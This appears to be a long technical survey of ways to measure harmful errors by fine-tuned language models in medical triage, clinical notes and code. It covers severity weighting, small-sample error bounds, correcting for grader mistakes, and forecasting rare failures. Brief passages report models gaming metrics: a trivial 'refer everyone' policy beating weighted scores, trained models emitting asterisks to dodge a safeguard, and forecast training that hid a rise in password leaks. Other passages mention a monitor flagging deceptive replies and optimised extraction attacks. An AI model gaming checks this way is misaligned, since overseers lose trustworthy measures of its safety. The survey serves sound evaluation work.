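| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentiment | 78.6 | 91.0 | 77.6 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| | News | 78.6 | 91.5 | 78.5 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| | Mathematics | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 35.5 | 26.8 |

The constraint kept harmful compliance close to its earlier level in every case, but that level was often poor. The initial safety training had raised the rate of harmful answers from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama, and the constraint preserved these higher rates. It only limits how much worse a model gets than its starting point, so it can't make an unsafe model safe.

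Constrained fine-tuning lowered accuracy slightly on sentiment but sometimes by a lot on mathematics. On mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning brought Qwen-3.5-4B to 63.3%, while the constrained version reached only 26.7%, slightly below the original model's 28.0%. Some existing methods did about as well as constrained fine-tuning on the easier tasks. On sentiment with Qwen-3.5-9B, two of them gave slightly fewer harmful answers and had higher accuracy.

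The constraint covers only the examples in the safety set, so a model could satisfy it and still start complying with a kind of request that the set doesn't include. Even within the set, the limit holds only approximately, because each training step estimates it from a small batch. The constraint also applies to the probability of particular written answers, not to what the model actually writes for a user. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that later work could score the model's own answers instead.

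The safety set in these experiments had no triage notes or prescriptions with known right answers, so the constraint didn't protect against errors on those tasks. A hospital could try the same method with a set of rare emergencies and their correct triage levels, to limit how many the model triages less accurately after fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab didn't test this use.

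## Which measures show harm rather than average error?

The most direct measure is expected harm. It multiplies how often each type of error occurs by how bad it is, then adds the results:

$$H = \sum_k f_k\, s_k$$

Here f_k is the frequency of error type k, and s_k is its severity. Counting errors without weighting them amounts to setting every s_k to 1.

Suppose two models each write directions for 1,000 prescriptions and make at most one error per prescription. Pharmacists grade each error as mild (scored 1), moderate (5) or severe (25).

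| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Mild errors | 90 | 30 |
| Moderate errors | 8 | 15 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Total harm | 180 | 480 |

Model D is more accurate than Model C but does 2.7 times as much harm. The exact weights hardly affect which model does more harm. If a severe error has weight w, the totals are 130 + 2w for C and 105 + 15w for D, so D does more harm whenever w is above 1.9. Two pharmacists who disagree about whether a severe error is 10 or 100 times as bad as a mild one would still both choose C. Studies that report this break-even weight let readers apply their own judgement of how bad a severe error is.

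### NOHARM: rating thousands of possible actions

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, ten from each of ten specialties. Eight language models suggested possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture, and physicians merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated how much good or harm each action would do. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it that way, so severe errors are probably undercounted.

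The first version of the study, from late 2025, tested 31 models zero-shot. The 2026 tests described earlier used a different set of models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The worst model in the first version made a potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases. Omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors but 76.6% of the severe ones, so a count that ignored severity would make omissions and commissions look equally important.

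The study also gives each model's number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error. A lower number means that more cases had such an error. It was 4.5 for the worst model, 11.5 for the best, and 3.5 for a policy of only reassuring the patient.

In drug trials, the number needed to harm usually compares a treatment with a control group. Here, reassurance can serve as the control. Reassurance carried potential for severe harm in about 29% of cases and the best model in about 9%, so using the best model instead would avoid that potential harm in about one of every five cases. The worst model would avoid it in one of every 16.

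The ranking changes if we count severe errors instead of cases. Reassurance produced 29 severe errors, about one in each affected case. GPT-4o mini and o4-mini each produced about 40, but these fell in at most 22 cases. Wu and colleagues write that doing nothing caused more potential harm than every model they tested. This is true of the number of cases affected but not of the number of severe errors.

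Their main safety score is closer to expected harm. The published settings give a mild error 1 point, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25, with a maximum of 25 points per case. The score for a case is

$$1 - \frac{\min(25,\ \text{points})}{25}$$

A plan with one moderate and two mild errors scores 0.72, and a plan with one severe error scores 0. Because of the maximum, a plan with three severe errors also scores 0. The models' average scores over all cases ranged from 46.1% to 69.5%.

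### What general benchmarks miss

Wu and colleagues compared their safety scores with five existing benchmarks. Only two had a statistically significant correlation with safety: GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions (0.61), and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers (0.64). Squaring these correlations shows that the two benchmarks account for 37% and 41% of the variation in safety scores, respectively. MedQA, the medical exam benchmark, had no significant correlation with safety. With only about 30 models, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship, but a hospital still can't use exam scores in place of a safety test.

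Caution isn't a good substitute for measuring harm either. The researchers measured restraint, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than of uncertain value, and found that safety was highest at moderate levels of it. GPT-5, which was restrained by default, gave safer advice when prompted to maximise benefit and minimise harm than when prompted to keep its list short and "avoid harm at all costs". Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less restrained, gave safer advice with the second prompt.

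Ten general physicians also worked through 30 of the cases without AI tools. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians on safety, and the worst scored 19.2 points lower than them. The specialists who set the standard might have scored higher than the best model.

Combining models improved safety without fine-tuning. One model wrote a plan, and one or two others reviewed and revised it to reduce harm. The five best three-model teams scored 8.0 points higher than the five best single models. Part of that gap may be luck, because the researchers tried many more teams than single models and so had more chances of a high score. Teams that combined models from different companies did better than three copies of one model. This fits the children's triage study, in which a vote among copies of one fine-tuned model missed more high-risk children than a single copy did.

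NOHARM now also runs on ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, where developers can submit new models. Each model writes a plan in its own words, and several language models compare it with the specialists' ratings. Having models write their own plans is closer to how doctors use such tools, but the judging models can misread a plan.

### CREOLA: which errors in clinical notes do more harm?

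Companies now sell software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested language models on this task using CREOLA, a platform where doctors mark errors sentence by sentence. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes such software. They ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, mostly with a 2023 version of GPT-4 writing the notes.

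Two doctors checked every sentence. A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support. An omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. Doctors marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 (notes) | 49,590 (transcripts) |
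| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Share judged major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The paper concludes that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to harm patients. This is true of a single error, since a hallucination was 2.6 times as likely to be major. But there were nine times as many omissions, so there were 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Hallucinations would do more harm overall only if a major hallucination were more than 3.4 times as harmful as a major omission.

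The two percentages, 1.47% and 3.45%, have different denominators, so comparing them directly makes omissions look only about twice as common, which understates the difference.

These totals also combine results from good and bad prompts, an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes, and another in which GPT-4 revised a deliberately flawed note, so they don't describe any single system. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

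Changing only the prompt removed many major errors. One revision told GPT-4 to include every important negative finding, such as the absence of a fever, and to mark missing information as unknown. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. In a version that filled in a fixed form, successive prompt changes reduced major omissions from 61 to 0.

Changes to the workflow could also increase errors. When GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts and then write the note from that list, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. The researchers repeatedly revised their prompts on the same small set of consultations, so the best results may overstate performance on new ones. They didn't try fine-tuning, but any test of a fine-tuned note-writer should compare it with a model prompted this well.

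Asgari and colleagues then estimated the risk of each error from its likelihood and its consequences, a rough form of expected harm. Their "medium" likelihood ranges from 10% to 60%. An error in 12% of notes therefore gets the same likelihood rating as an equally serious error in 55%, although it would do less than a quarter of the harm.

### Direction and size of triage errors

In triage, a measure of harm has to separate errors that delay care from errors that waste it. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on judging how soon a person should seek care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. Each model saw the same cases in two formats. In one, it chose from four options. In the other, it replied conversationally, and GPT-4.1 judged how urgent the reply made the case sound. The table gives results for three of the models on 527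 clear cases.

| Model | Format | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Four options | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Four options | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Four options | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Conversation | 71.9% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conversation | 76.7% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Conversation | 77.2% | 4.9% | 17.8% |

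With four options, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model, but it under-triaged about 37 people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro under-triaged about 13. Gemini over-triaged about 55 more people than Claude did. Gemini therefore does less harm if under-triaging someone is more than about 2.3 times as bad as over-triaging them, and most doctors would probably accept that it is.

GPT-5.4 was as accurate in conversation as on multiple-choice questions, but its under-triage rate doubled in conversation. All 12 models under-triaged more and over-triaged less in conversation. Some of this shift may come from how GPT-4.1 read the replies, although it agreed with human readers about as often as those readers agreed with each other. A hospital that tests a chatbot with multiple-choice questions could seriously underestimate how often it will tell people to wait when they need care sooner.

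The size of an error matters as well. Rating a patient one level too low may mean a longer wait, while rating them three levels too low may mean no treatment that day. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, used 4,041 simulated triage conversations based on real emergency records, and measured under-triage of at least r levels:

$$U^{(r)} = \Pr(\hat y - y \ge r)$$

Here y is the level the hospital recorded, and ŷ is the model's answer. On the Emergency Severity Index, a higher number means less urgent. The ranking of the 11 models changed with r. Claude Fable 5 had the highest macro-F1 (0.321) but under-triaged 41.3% of patients, slightly more than MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model with the lowest macro-F1 (0.135). However, Fable and GPT-5.6 made fewer large errors than several of the open models.

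A measure of only the largest errors can also mislead. The researchers defined severe under-triage as assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. MedGemma made no such errors, but only because it never assigned level 4 or 5. A program that put every patient at level 3 would do equally well on this measure.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidence could warn staff about severe under-triage. Each model scored every triage level for a case, and the researchers compared the top scores in correctly triaged cases with those in severely under-triaged cases. Most models with enough cases to compare were at least as confident when they severely under-triaged as when they were correct. For those models, a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a nurse would miss many of the most dangerous errors. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made these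 errors, so such a rule might work for them.

### Gaming a weighted score by referring everyone

Giving dangerous errors more weight creates a new problem, because a model can avoid them all by treating every patient as an emergency. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), from the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, provides figures for testing this. The company gave 20 models the symptoms and histories of 900 synthetic patients and asked whether each patient needed action beyond routine care. A potentially serious condition was present in 640 patients and absent in 260. The benchmark gives a missed serious patient 7 times the weight of an unnecessary referral.

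We can turn these costs into a simple severity-weighted accuracy:

$$1 - \frac{\text{harm done}}{\text{greatest possible harm}}$$

The table applies it to three of the models and two trivial policies, judged only on whether they referred the right patients. The first weighted score counts the serious and benign groups equally, and the second uses the actual mix of 640 and 260.

| Model or policy | Serious patients missed | Benign patients referred | Weighted, equal groups | Weighted, actual mix |
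|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% | 94.9% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 30.4% | 92.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| Refer everyone | 0% | 100% | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| Refer nobody | 100% | 0% | 12.5% | 5.5% |

A program could reach a weighted accuracy of 94.5% by referring everyone, without reading any records. That approach scores higher than 10 of the 20 models when the groups are in their actual proportions, but higher than only three when the groups are equal.

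In an ordinary clinic, where serious conditions are much rarer, referring nobody would do well by this measure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill and each model's error rates stay the same. Referring nobody would incur 70 penalty points, from 10 misses at 7 points each. Claude Opus 5.5 would incur about 276, nearly all from unnecessary referrals, and none of the 20 models would incur fewer than 100. Most people would reject a policy that misses every serious illness, so the 7-to-1 ratio is probably too low for such a clinic. The models' error rates might also be lower there, since the benchmark's benign patients aren't typical of people who see a doctor.

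Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* makes its score harder to game in two ways. A model gets full credit for a referral only if it names the right danger, and naming the wrong one carries a 1-point penalty. The scale is also set so that a policy of referring every patient for a possible heart attack scores zero, and anything below zero is worse than that policy. A perfect model scores 100, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5 and referring nobody scores −301.4.

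These changes don't fully remove the problem. A policy that referred everyone but always named the right danger would score 42.7, higher than 5 of the 20 models. A real system would have to work out what was wrong with the seriously ill patients to follow this policy, but a model that is good at diagnosis could still score fairly well without ever telling a patient that routine care is enough.

### Objections to measuring harm

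Severity weights involve judgement, but so does accuracy, which treats all errors as equal, an assumption few doctors would defend. Varying the weights shows whether the ranking depends on them. Wu and colleagues tested a range of weights and chose values in a region where the five safest models stayed mostly the same. Sometimes another setting matters more than the weights, as with the constant in the geometric score for air traffic control.

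A more serious difficulty is that experts disagree about the right answers. In *AcuityBench*, five emergency physicians rated each of 667 cases, and on 217 their ratings were too far apart to settle on an answer. Agreement on those cases was 0.041, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *AcuityBench* left those cases out of its accuracy figures, which is reasonable but makes the test easier than real work. In MedSafe-Dx, reviewers judged 27.0% of model answers unsafe on the cases the benchmark excluded, compared with 14.8% on the cases it kept.

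Mistakes in the answer key become a bigger problem as models improve. An earlier version of MedSafe-Dx gave every patient with the same condition the same severity, so it treated anaemia as benign even in a patient who was taking a blood thinner and had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. The company checked 150 cases against the medical literature. Its reviewers could decide 142 of them, and the old answers were wrong for 37 of those. Of the nine serious misses counted against GPT-5.6 Terra under the old answers, the reviewers agreed that only one was unsafe. The reviewers were AI models, some of which appear in the ranking, so doctors still need to check the corrected answers. Good models make so few apparent severe errors that reading every one by hand is usually feasible.

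A single combined score also hides trade-offs that matter when choosing a model. On MedSafe-Dx, GPT-5.2 scored 60.9 and Kimi K3 scored 58.7. GPT-5.2 missed 2.0% of serious cases and referred 40.4% of benign ones, while Kimi K3 missed 5.0% and referred 26.1%. A clinic with plenty of appointments might prefer GPT-5.2, and one with long waiting lists might prefer Kimi K3.

Finally, the errors or patients in a test may not resemble real ones. In the ultrasound study, the ranking of the leading models reversed when they were tested on natural errors instead of planted ones. MedSafe-Dx's synthetic patients sometimes have symptoms that don't fit their illness, and its software turns jaundice into a "yellow skin lesion". NOHARM avoids most of these problems by using real consultations. However, these were written questions, mostly about patients who were not in immediate danger, so its results may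 not apply to emergency care.

### What a study should report at minimum

The basic measure is a table of errors by severity and direction, with counts as well as percentages. For triage, the table gives the number of patients rated one, two or more levels too low, and the same for too high. For advice or notes, it gives the number of omissions and commissions at each level of severity. Readers can then decide how much weight to give each kind of error. A dangerous downgrade rate is also useful, but only if it is reported with the number of patients who could have been downgraded and the number of answers that software couldn't read. Each rate also needs a confidence interval, because severe errors are often few.

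The same table should include trivial policies, such as referring everyone, referring nobody and always choosing the most common level, since they take almost no effort to run. If a trivial policy scores close to the best model on some measure, that measure isn't enough for choosing a model.

The people who normally do the work should be tested on the same cases as the model and scored against the same answers. Published figures for human error often use a different standard. In the Californian study, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits, judged by the care each patient turned out to need. The models in *ELICITED* under-triaged between 33.7% and 62.1% of patients, judged by the level a nurse had recorded. These figures can't show how much worse the models were than nurses, because the nurses in *ELICITED* would have an under-triage rate of zero by definition.

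To show what fine-tuning does, a study also needs to compare the same model before and after training, with a carefully written prompt for both. NOHARM, CREOLA, *AcuityBench*, *ELICITED* and MedSafe-Dx all lack this comparison. The children's triage study included it. Any team that fine-tunes an open model already has the earlier version and can run it on the same test cases.

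## How many tests does it take to trust a low error rate?

If a model makes no dangerous errors in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A tester therefore needs about 300,000 tests without a dangerous error to show that a model makes fewer than one in 100,000 cases. Most published comparisons used a few hundred to a few thousand cases, too few to show whether fine-tuning changed how often a rare error occurs. Some newer methods need far fewer labelled answers, but they depend on strong assumptions.

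### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all cases, and a tester draws n cases at random. The chance that the model passes every one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. If the true rate were higher, a perfect result would be even less likely than that. Setting the chance to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

$$n \log(1-p) = \log 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

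For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 353 | 0.85%, or 1 in 118 |
| 2,000 | 0.15%, or 1 in 667 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

The first row describes a test about as large as the children's triage test. But only about 60 of the children in that test were at high risk, and only their cases count towards the rate at which a model misses high-risk children. Even a model that missed none of the 60 could have a true miss rate of up to 5%.

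Drug regulators face the same problem when a feared side effect doesn't appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three over rates based on voluntary reports, even though the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. For a language model, the equivalent question is what share of failures the grader would catch. If it catches 90%, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n.

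Testing a rare type of case directly can take far fewer tests than random sampling. In the earlier example, torn aortas make up 0.1% of a hospital's triage notes. If a model correctly rates all 300 test patients with torn aortas, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such patients, so this error affects fewer than one note in 100,000. A random sample would need 300,000 notes to give the same assurance. This method works only for types of cases that the tester knows about, and only if the 300 patients are typical of their type.

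### Comparing two rare error rates

To find out whether fine-tuning reduced an error, a study has to compare two rates. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of tests needed for each model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% takes about 23,500 tests per model.

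With 1,000 tests each, the worse model would fail about twice and the better one about once. By chance, the better model would make more errors in about 18% of such studies, and the two would tie in another 21%.

To detect a halving of a rare error rate p, a study needs about 47/p tests per model. A study with 350 cases can therefore reliably detect a halving only if the original rate is about 12% or higher.

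Giving both models the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. In the best case, the better model fails only where the worse one also fails, and about 7,850 cases are enough to distinguish an error rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%. That is still several times the size of most tests described so far.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Reading tens of thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the grader. Suppose the tested model fails in 0.1% of cases, and the grader flags 90% of the failures but also 1% of the good answers. The table shows the result for 100,000 answers.

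| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 |
| Good answers | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged answers, about 8%, are real failures. The apparent failure rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true rate. If fine-tuning halved the true rate, the apparent rate would fall only to 1.04%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians have used since 1978. For failures, it is

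$$r = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

Here r is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures that the grader flags, and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. In the example, r = (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the true rate.

The difficulty is that f has to be known very precisely. Suppose people check 1,000 good answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10. Chance could easily have moved that 1% by 0.6 points either way, so the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 0.8%. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which for failures is

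$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-r)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_{\text{good}}} + r^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_{\text{fail}}}}{(s-f)^2}$$

where p̂ is the share flagged among n answers, and m_good and m_fail are the numbers of good and failed answers that people checked. When r is 0.1%, r² is one in a million, so uncertainty about s hardly matters and uncertainty about f dominates. Pinning the failure rate down to within 0.05 points would take about 190,000 good answers checked by people, more than the test itself contained.

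Reading only the flagged answers takes people much less work. In the example, they would read 1,089 answers instead of 100,000 and find 90 real failures. They would still miss the 10 that the grader missed, and a random check of 1,000 unflagged answers would probably find none of them. The tester can estimate how many failures the grader misses by giving it known failures, preferably natural rather than planted ones.

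A grader may also make different mistakes on different models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured grader quality as s − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler found that using the same correction for both models could make the worse one appear better, with high statistical confidence.

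The share of good answers that a grader wrongly flags could easily differ before and after fine-tuning, because training changes the style of a model's answers. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 0.1%, but the grader wrongly flags 0.8% of the fine-tuned model's good answers instead of 1%. The apparent failure rate falls from 1.09% to 0.89%, which looks like an improvement twice the size of the true rate. People need to check the grader separately on each model's answers.

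### Repeated samples and unfamiliar cases

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers often sample each prompt many times. But 50 prompts sampled 40 times each are not equivalent to 2,000 independent tests.

Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in 100 and never on the others, so its true failure rate is 1%. A tester runs 50 prompts repeatedly, for 2,000 runs in total. There is a 61% chance that the model fails on none of the 50, so the tester will probably see 2,000 passes and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.15%. Repeating a prompt always gives the same result here, so the tester should calculate the bound from the 50 prompts, which makes it 6%.

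Real prompts differ greatly in risk, though less extremely than this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a small share of prompts often carries much of the risk, while many others have a low but real chance of producing a bad answer. Sampling one prompt repeatedly helps measure that chance for the prompt, but it can't show how common risky prompts are. The same is true of testing many reworded versions of one patient's case.

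The bound also holds only for cases like those tested. A random test sample can miss a rare type of patient, so a model could fail on every such patient and still pass. If the model is then used at a hospital where these patients are common, its failure rate could be many times the bound.

People who look for failures can also find them far more often than random testing does, as contractors did when they attacked Redwood Research's injury filter.

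### ALE: making a rare failure common

Developers usually measure rare failures by drawing very large samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which a monitor flagged 0.17% of replies to 100,000 prompts as deceptive. False alarms alone could explain a rate that low if the monitor wrongly flagged one honest reply in 600.

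When fine-tuning has made a failure rare, ALE instead reverses the change that fine-tuning made until the failure becomes common. It measures the failure rate there and uses it to estimate the rate in the fine-tuned model.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B writes one line of Python to compare a secret token, such as a login code, with one a user supplied. An ordinary comparison can stop at the first wrong character, so an attacker can learn from its timing how much of a guess is right. The researchers fine-tuned the model to use Python's secure comparison function, which avoids this, and counted an ordinary comparison as a failure.

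The original and fine-tuned models typically produced no failures in 2,000 samples each, so a test of that size couldn't show whether fine-tuning had helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand samples to confirm that it had.

ALE's first step is to create a series of altered models. If p_M(u) is the original model's probability for the next token u, and p_N(u) is the fine-tuned model's, the altered model's probability p_α(u) is given by

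$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\,[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)] - \log Z$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values move past the original, away from the fine-tuned model.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and fine-tuning lowered the probability of the insecure one from 1% to 0.1%, cutting its odds about tenfold. Each increase of 1 in α then raises the odds about tenfold, so the insecure token's probability rises from 1% at α = 0 to about 9% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

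The next step is to choose α. The logarithm of the failure rate often rises in a nearly straight line as α increases, then flattens as failures approach 100%. ALE estimates the upper end of the straight part without labels, by measuring how far the altered model's outputs have moved from the original's. In the token example, this gave α = 4.5.

The researchers then drew 1,024 answers at that setting and labelled them. Of these, 124 were failures, a rate of 12.1%. To work back to the real rate, ALE also needs the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so its slope on the logarithmic scale is the average slope of the failing answers in the sample. The software can calculate each of these from the token probabilities of the two models. If α* is the chosen setting, P* the failure rate there and s the slope, the estimated rate at any other setting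 β is

$$P(\beta) = P^*\, e^{(\beta - \alpha^*)\,s}$$

The fine-tuned model, at β = −1, is 5.5 steps from 4.5. With an illustrative slope of 1.5, its estimated failure rate would be about 0.003%. A slope of 1.3 would triple that estimate, so a small error in the slope can change it substantially.

### How well ALE works

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 from single lines of code and 12 from whole functions. ALE was within a factor of three for 37 of them, including rates of a few in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled answers and a larger number of unlabelled ones. With the same number of labels, direct sampling of the single-line tasks found no failures for 30 of 49 rates.

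An estimate that may be off by a factor of three can distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but it can't show that fine-tuning halved a rate. For the whole functions, ALE's worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. Estimates that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

The eightfold underestimate involved code for reading a file from a web user. In all eight failures in the direct count, the code used the safe method of reading the file but mishandled one type of error. The benchmark counted these as security failures, although nothing showed that the code was insecure. ALE can only estimate how often a model fails a given test, so the test has to identify harmful errors.

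There are other reasons for caution about the figure of 37 out of 41. It covers only rates for which direct sampling had found at least five failures, so it doesn't show how ALE performs on rarer failures. It also leaves out a task where more than half of the amplified answers failed, under a rule that ALE gives no estimate in such cases. The researchers added the rule after seeing the direct count for this task. Without it, ALE's two estimates for the task would have been 11 and 71 times too high.

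Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, can partially check each estimate using the same 1,024 answers. It weights each failure by how much more or less likely that failure is under the fine-tuned model. It doesn't need a straight line, but it can count only the kinds of failure that appear in the amplified sample. For one function, the amplified failures included none of the failing programs from the direct count, and importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, while ALE's estimate was 31% too high.

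ALE requires access to both models' full token probabilities. Developers and users of open models have this access, but customers of commercial services usually don't. The tester must also specify the failure in advance. Fine-tuning must have made that failure less likely, because reversing the training won't make an error more common if the training never affected it.

The study covered one model and fixed coding prompts, so its accuracy on medical or legal tasks is unknown. ALE measures how often a model fails on those prompts, but doesn't identify the patients for whom it fails. It may be unnecessary for triage, because if the answer is a single number, software can read the model's probability for each level directly. ALE is more useful for longer outputs such as code or letters, where there are too many possible failures to list.

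### Forecasting the worst case among many prompts

Jones and colleagues studied how likely a model is to fail on the riskiest of 100,000 prompts. Their method starts by measuring the probability of a specified bad answer to each prompt in a much smaller sample. These probabilities are useful even if the model never gives a bad answer during testing.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for the riskiest prompts,

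$$-\log(-\log Q(n))$$

rises in a straight line with log n. It fits the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample and extends it to larger numbers.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of one in 9 million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 160,000. Then −log Q falls by a quarter, from 16 to 12. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast is about one in 8,100 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and one in 850 for the riskiest of 100,000.

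Small probabilities also add up over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

Most of the tests asked for instructions to make dangerous substances, so they measured harmful compliance rather than harmful errors. The models were versions of Claude from 2024. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The main results concerned the probability of one exact answer, so a reworded answer with the same dangerous content didn't count.

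The researchers assumed that later prompts would be of the same kind as the tested ones. They didn't test what happens when users change how they use a model or attackers adapt to it.

### When the forecasts are too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It used real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, forecasts made from 44 prompts were too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend from smaller to larger models.

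Larger samples may help. In a related test with the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and too high by a larger margin with 25,000.

A forecast of the worst case can be far too low if the sample misses a rare type of prompt. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while the 891 prompts representing later use usually contained at least one. If the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts is only weakly related to how it handles attacks, no formula based on ordinary prompts can forecast the worst case.

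Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the formula. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test sample and a larger set representing deployment. They forecast the highest risk scores in the larger set and trained the model to reduce the error:

$$\sum_j w_j\,(\hat Q_j - Y_j)^2$$

Here Q̂_j is the forecast for the j-th highest risk score, Y_j is the actual score, and w_j is a weight. The model could reduce this error by becoming riskier, so the main method blocks any part of an update that would directly raise a risk score.

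In the password game, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for Qwen3-0.6B, so the typical error became about eight times smaller. Training the same model only to stop leaking the password reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

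### What this training could conceal

A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out the block on rising risk scores and used a fixed split of the prompts, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Reporting only the forecast error would have made this look like a success.

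Training can also improve the forecast by damaging the model's normal behaviour. In the first runs on toxic prompts, all twelve trained models had more accurate forecasts and much lower risk scores. But the safeguard meant to preserve normal behaviour checked the wrong part of the output, and the models learned to begin every reply with asterisks. The three models that the researchers tested on ordinary questions gave no usable answers. The researchers don't count these runs as evidence for the method, and they corrected the safeguard in the later, gentler version.

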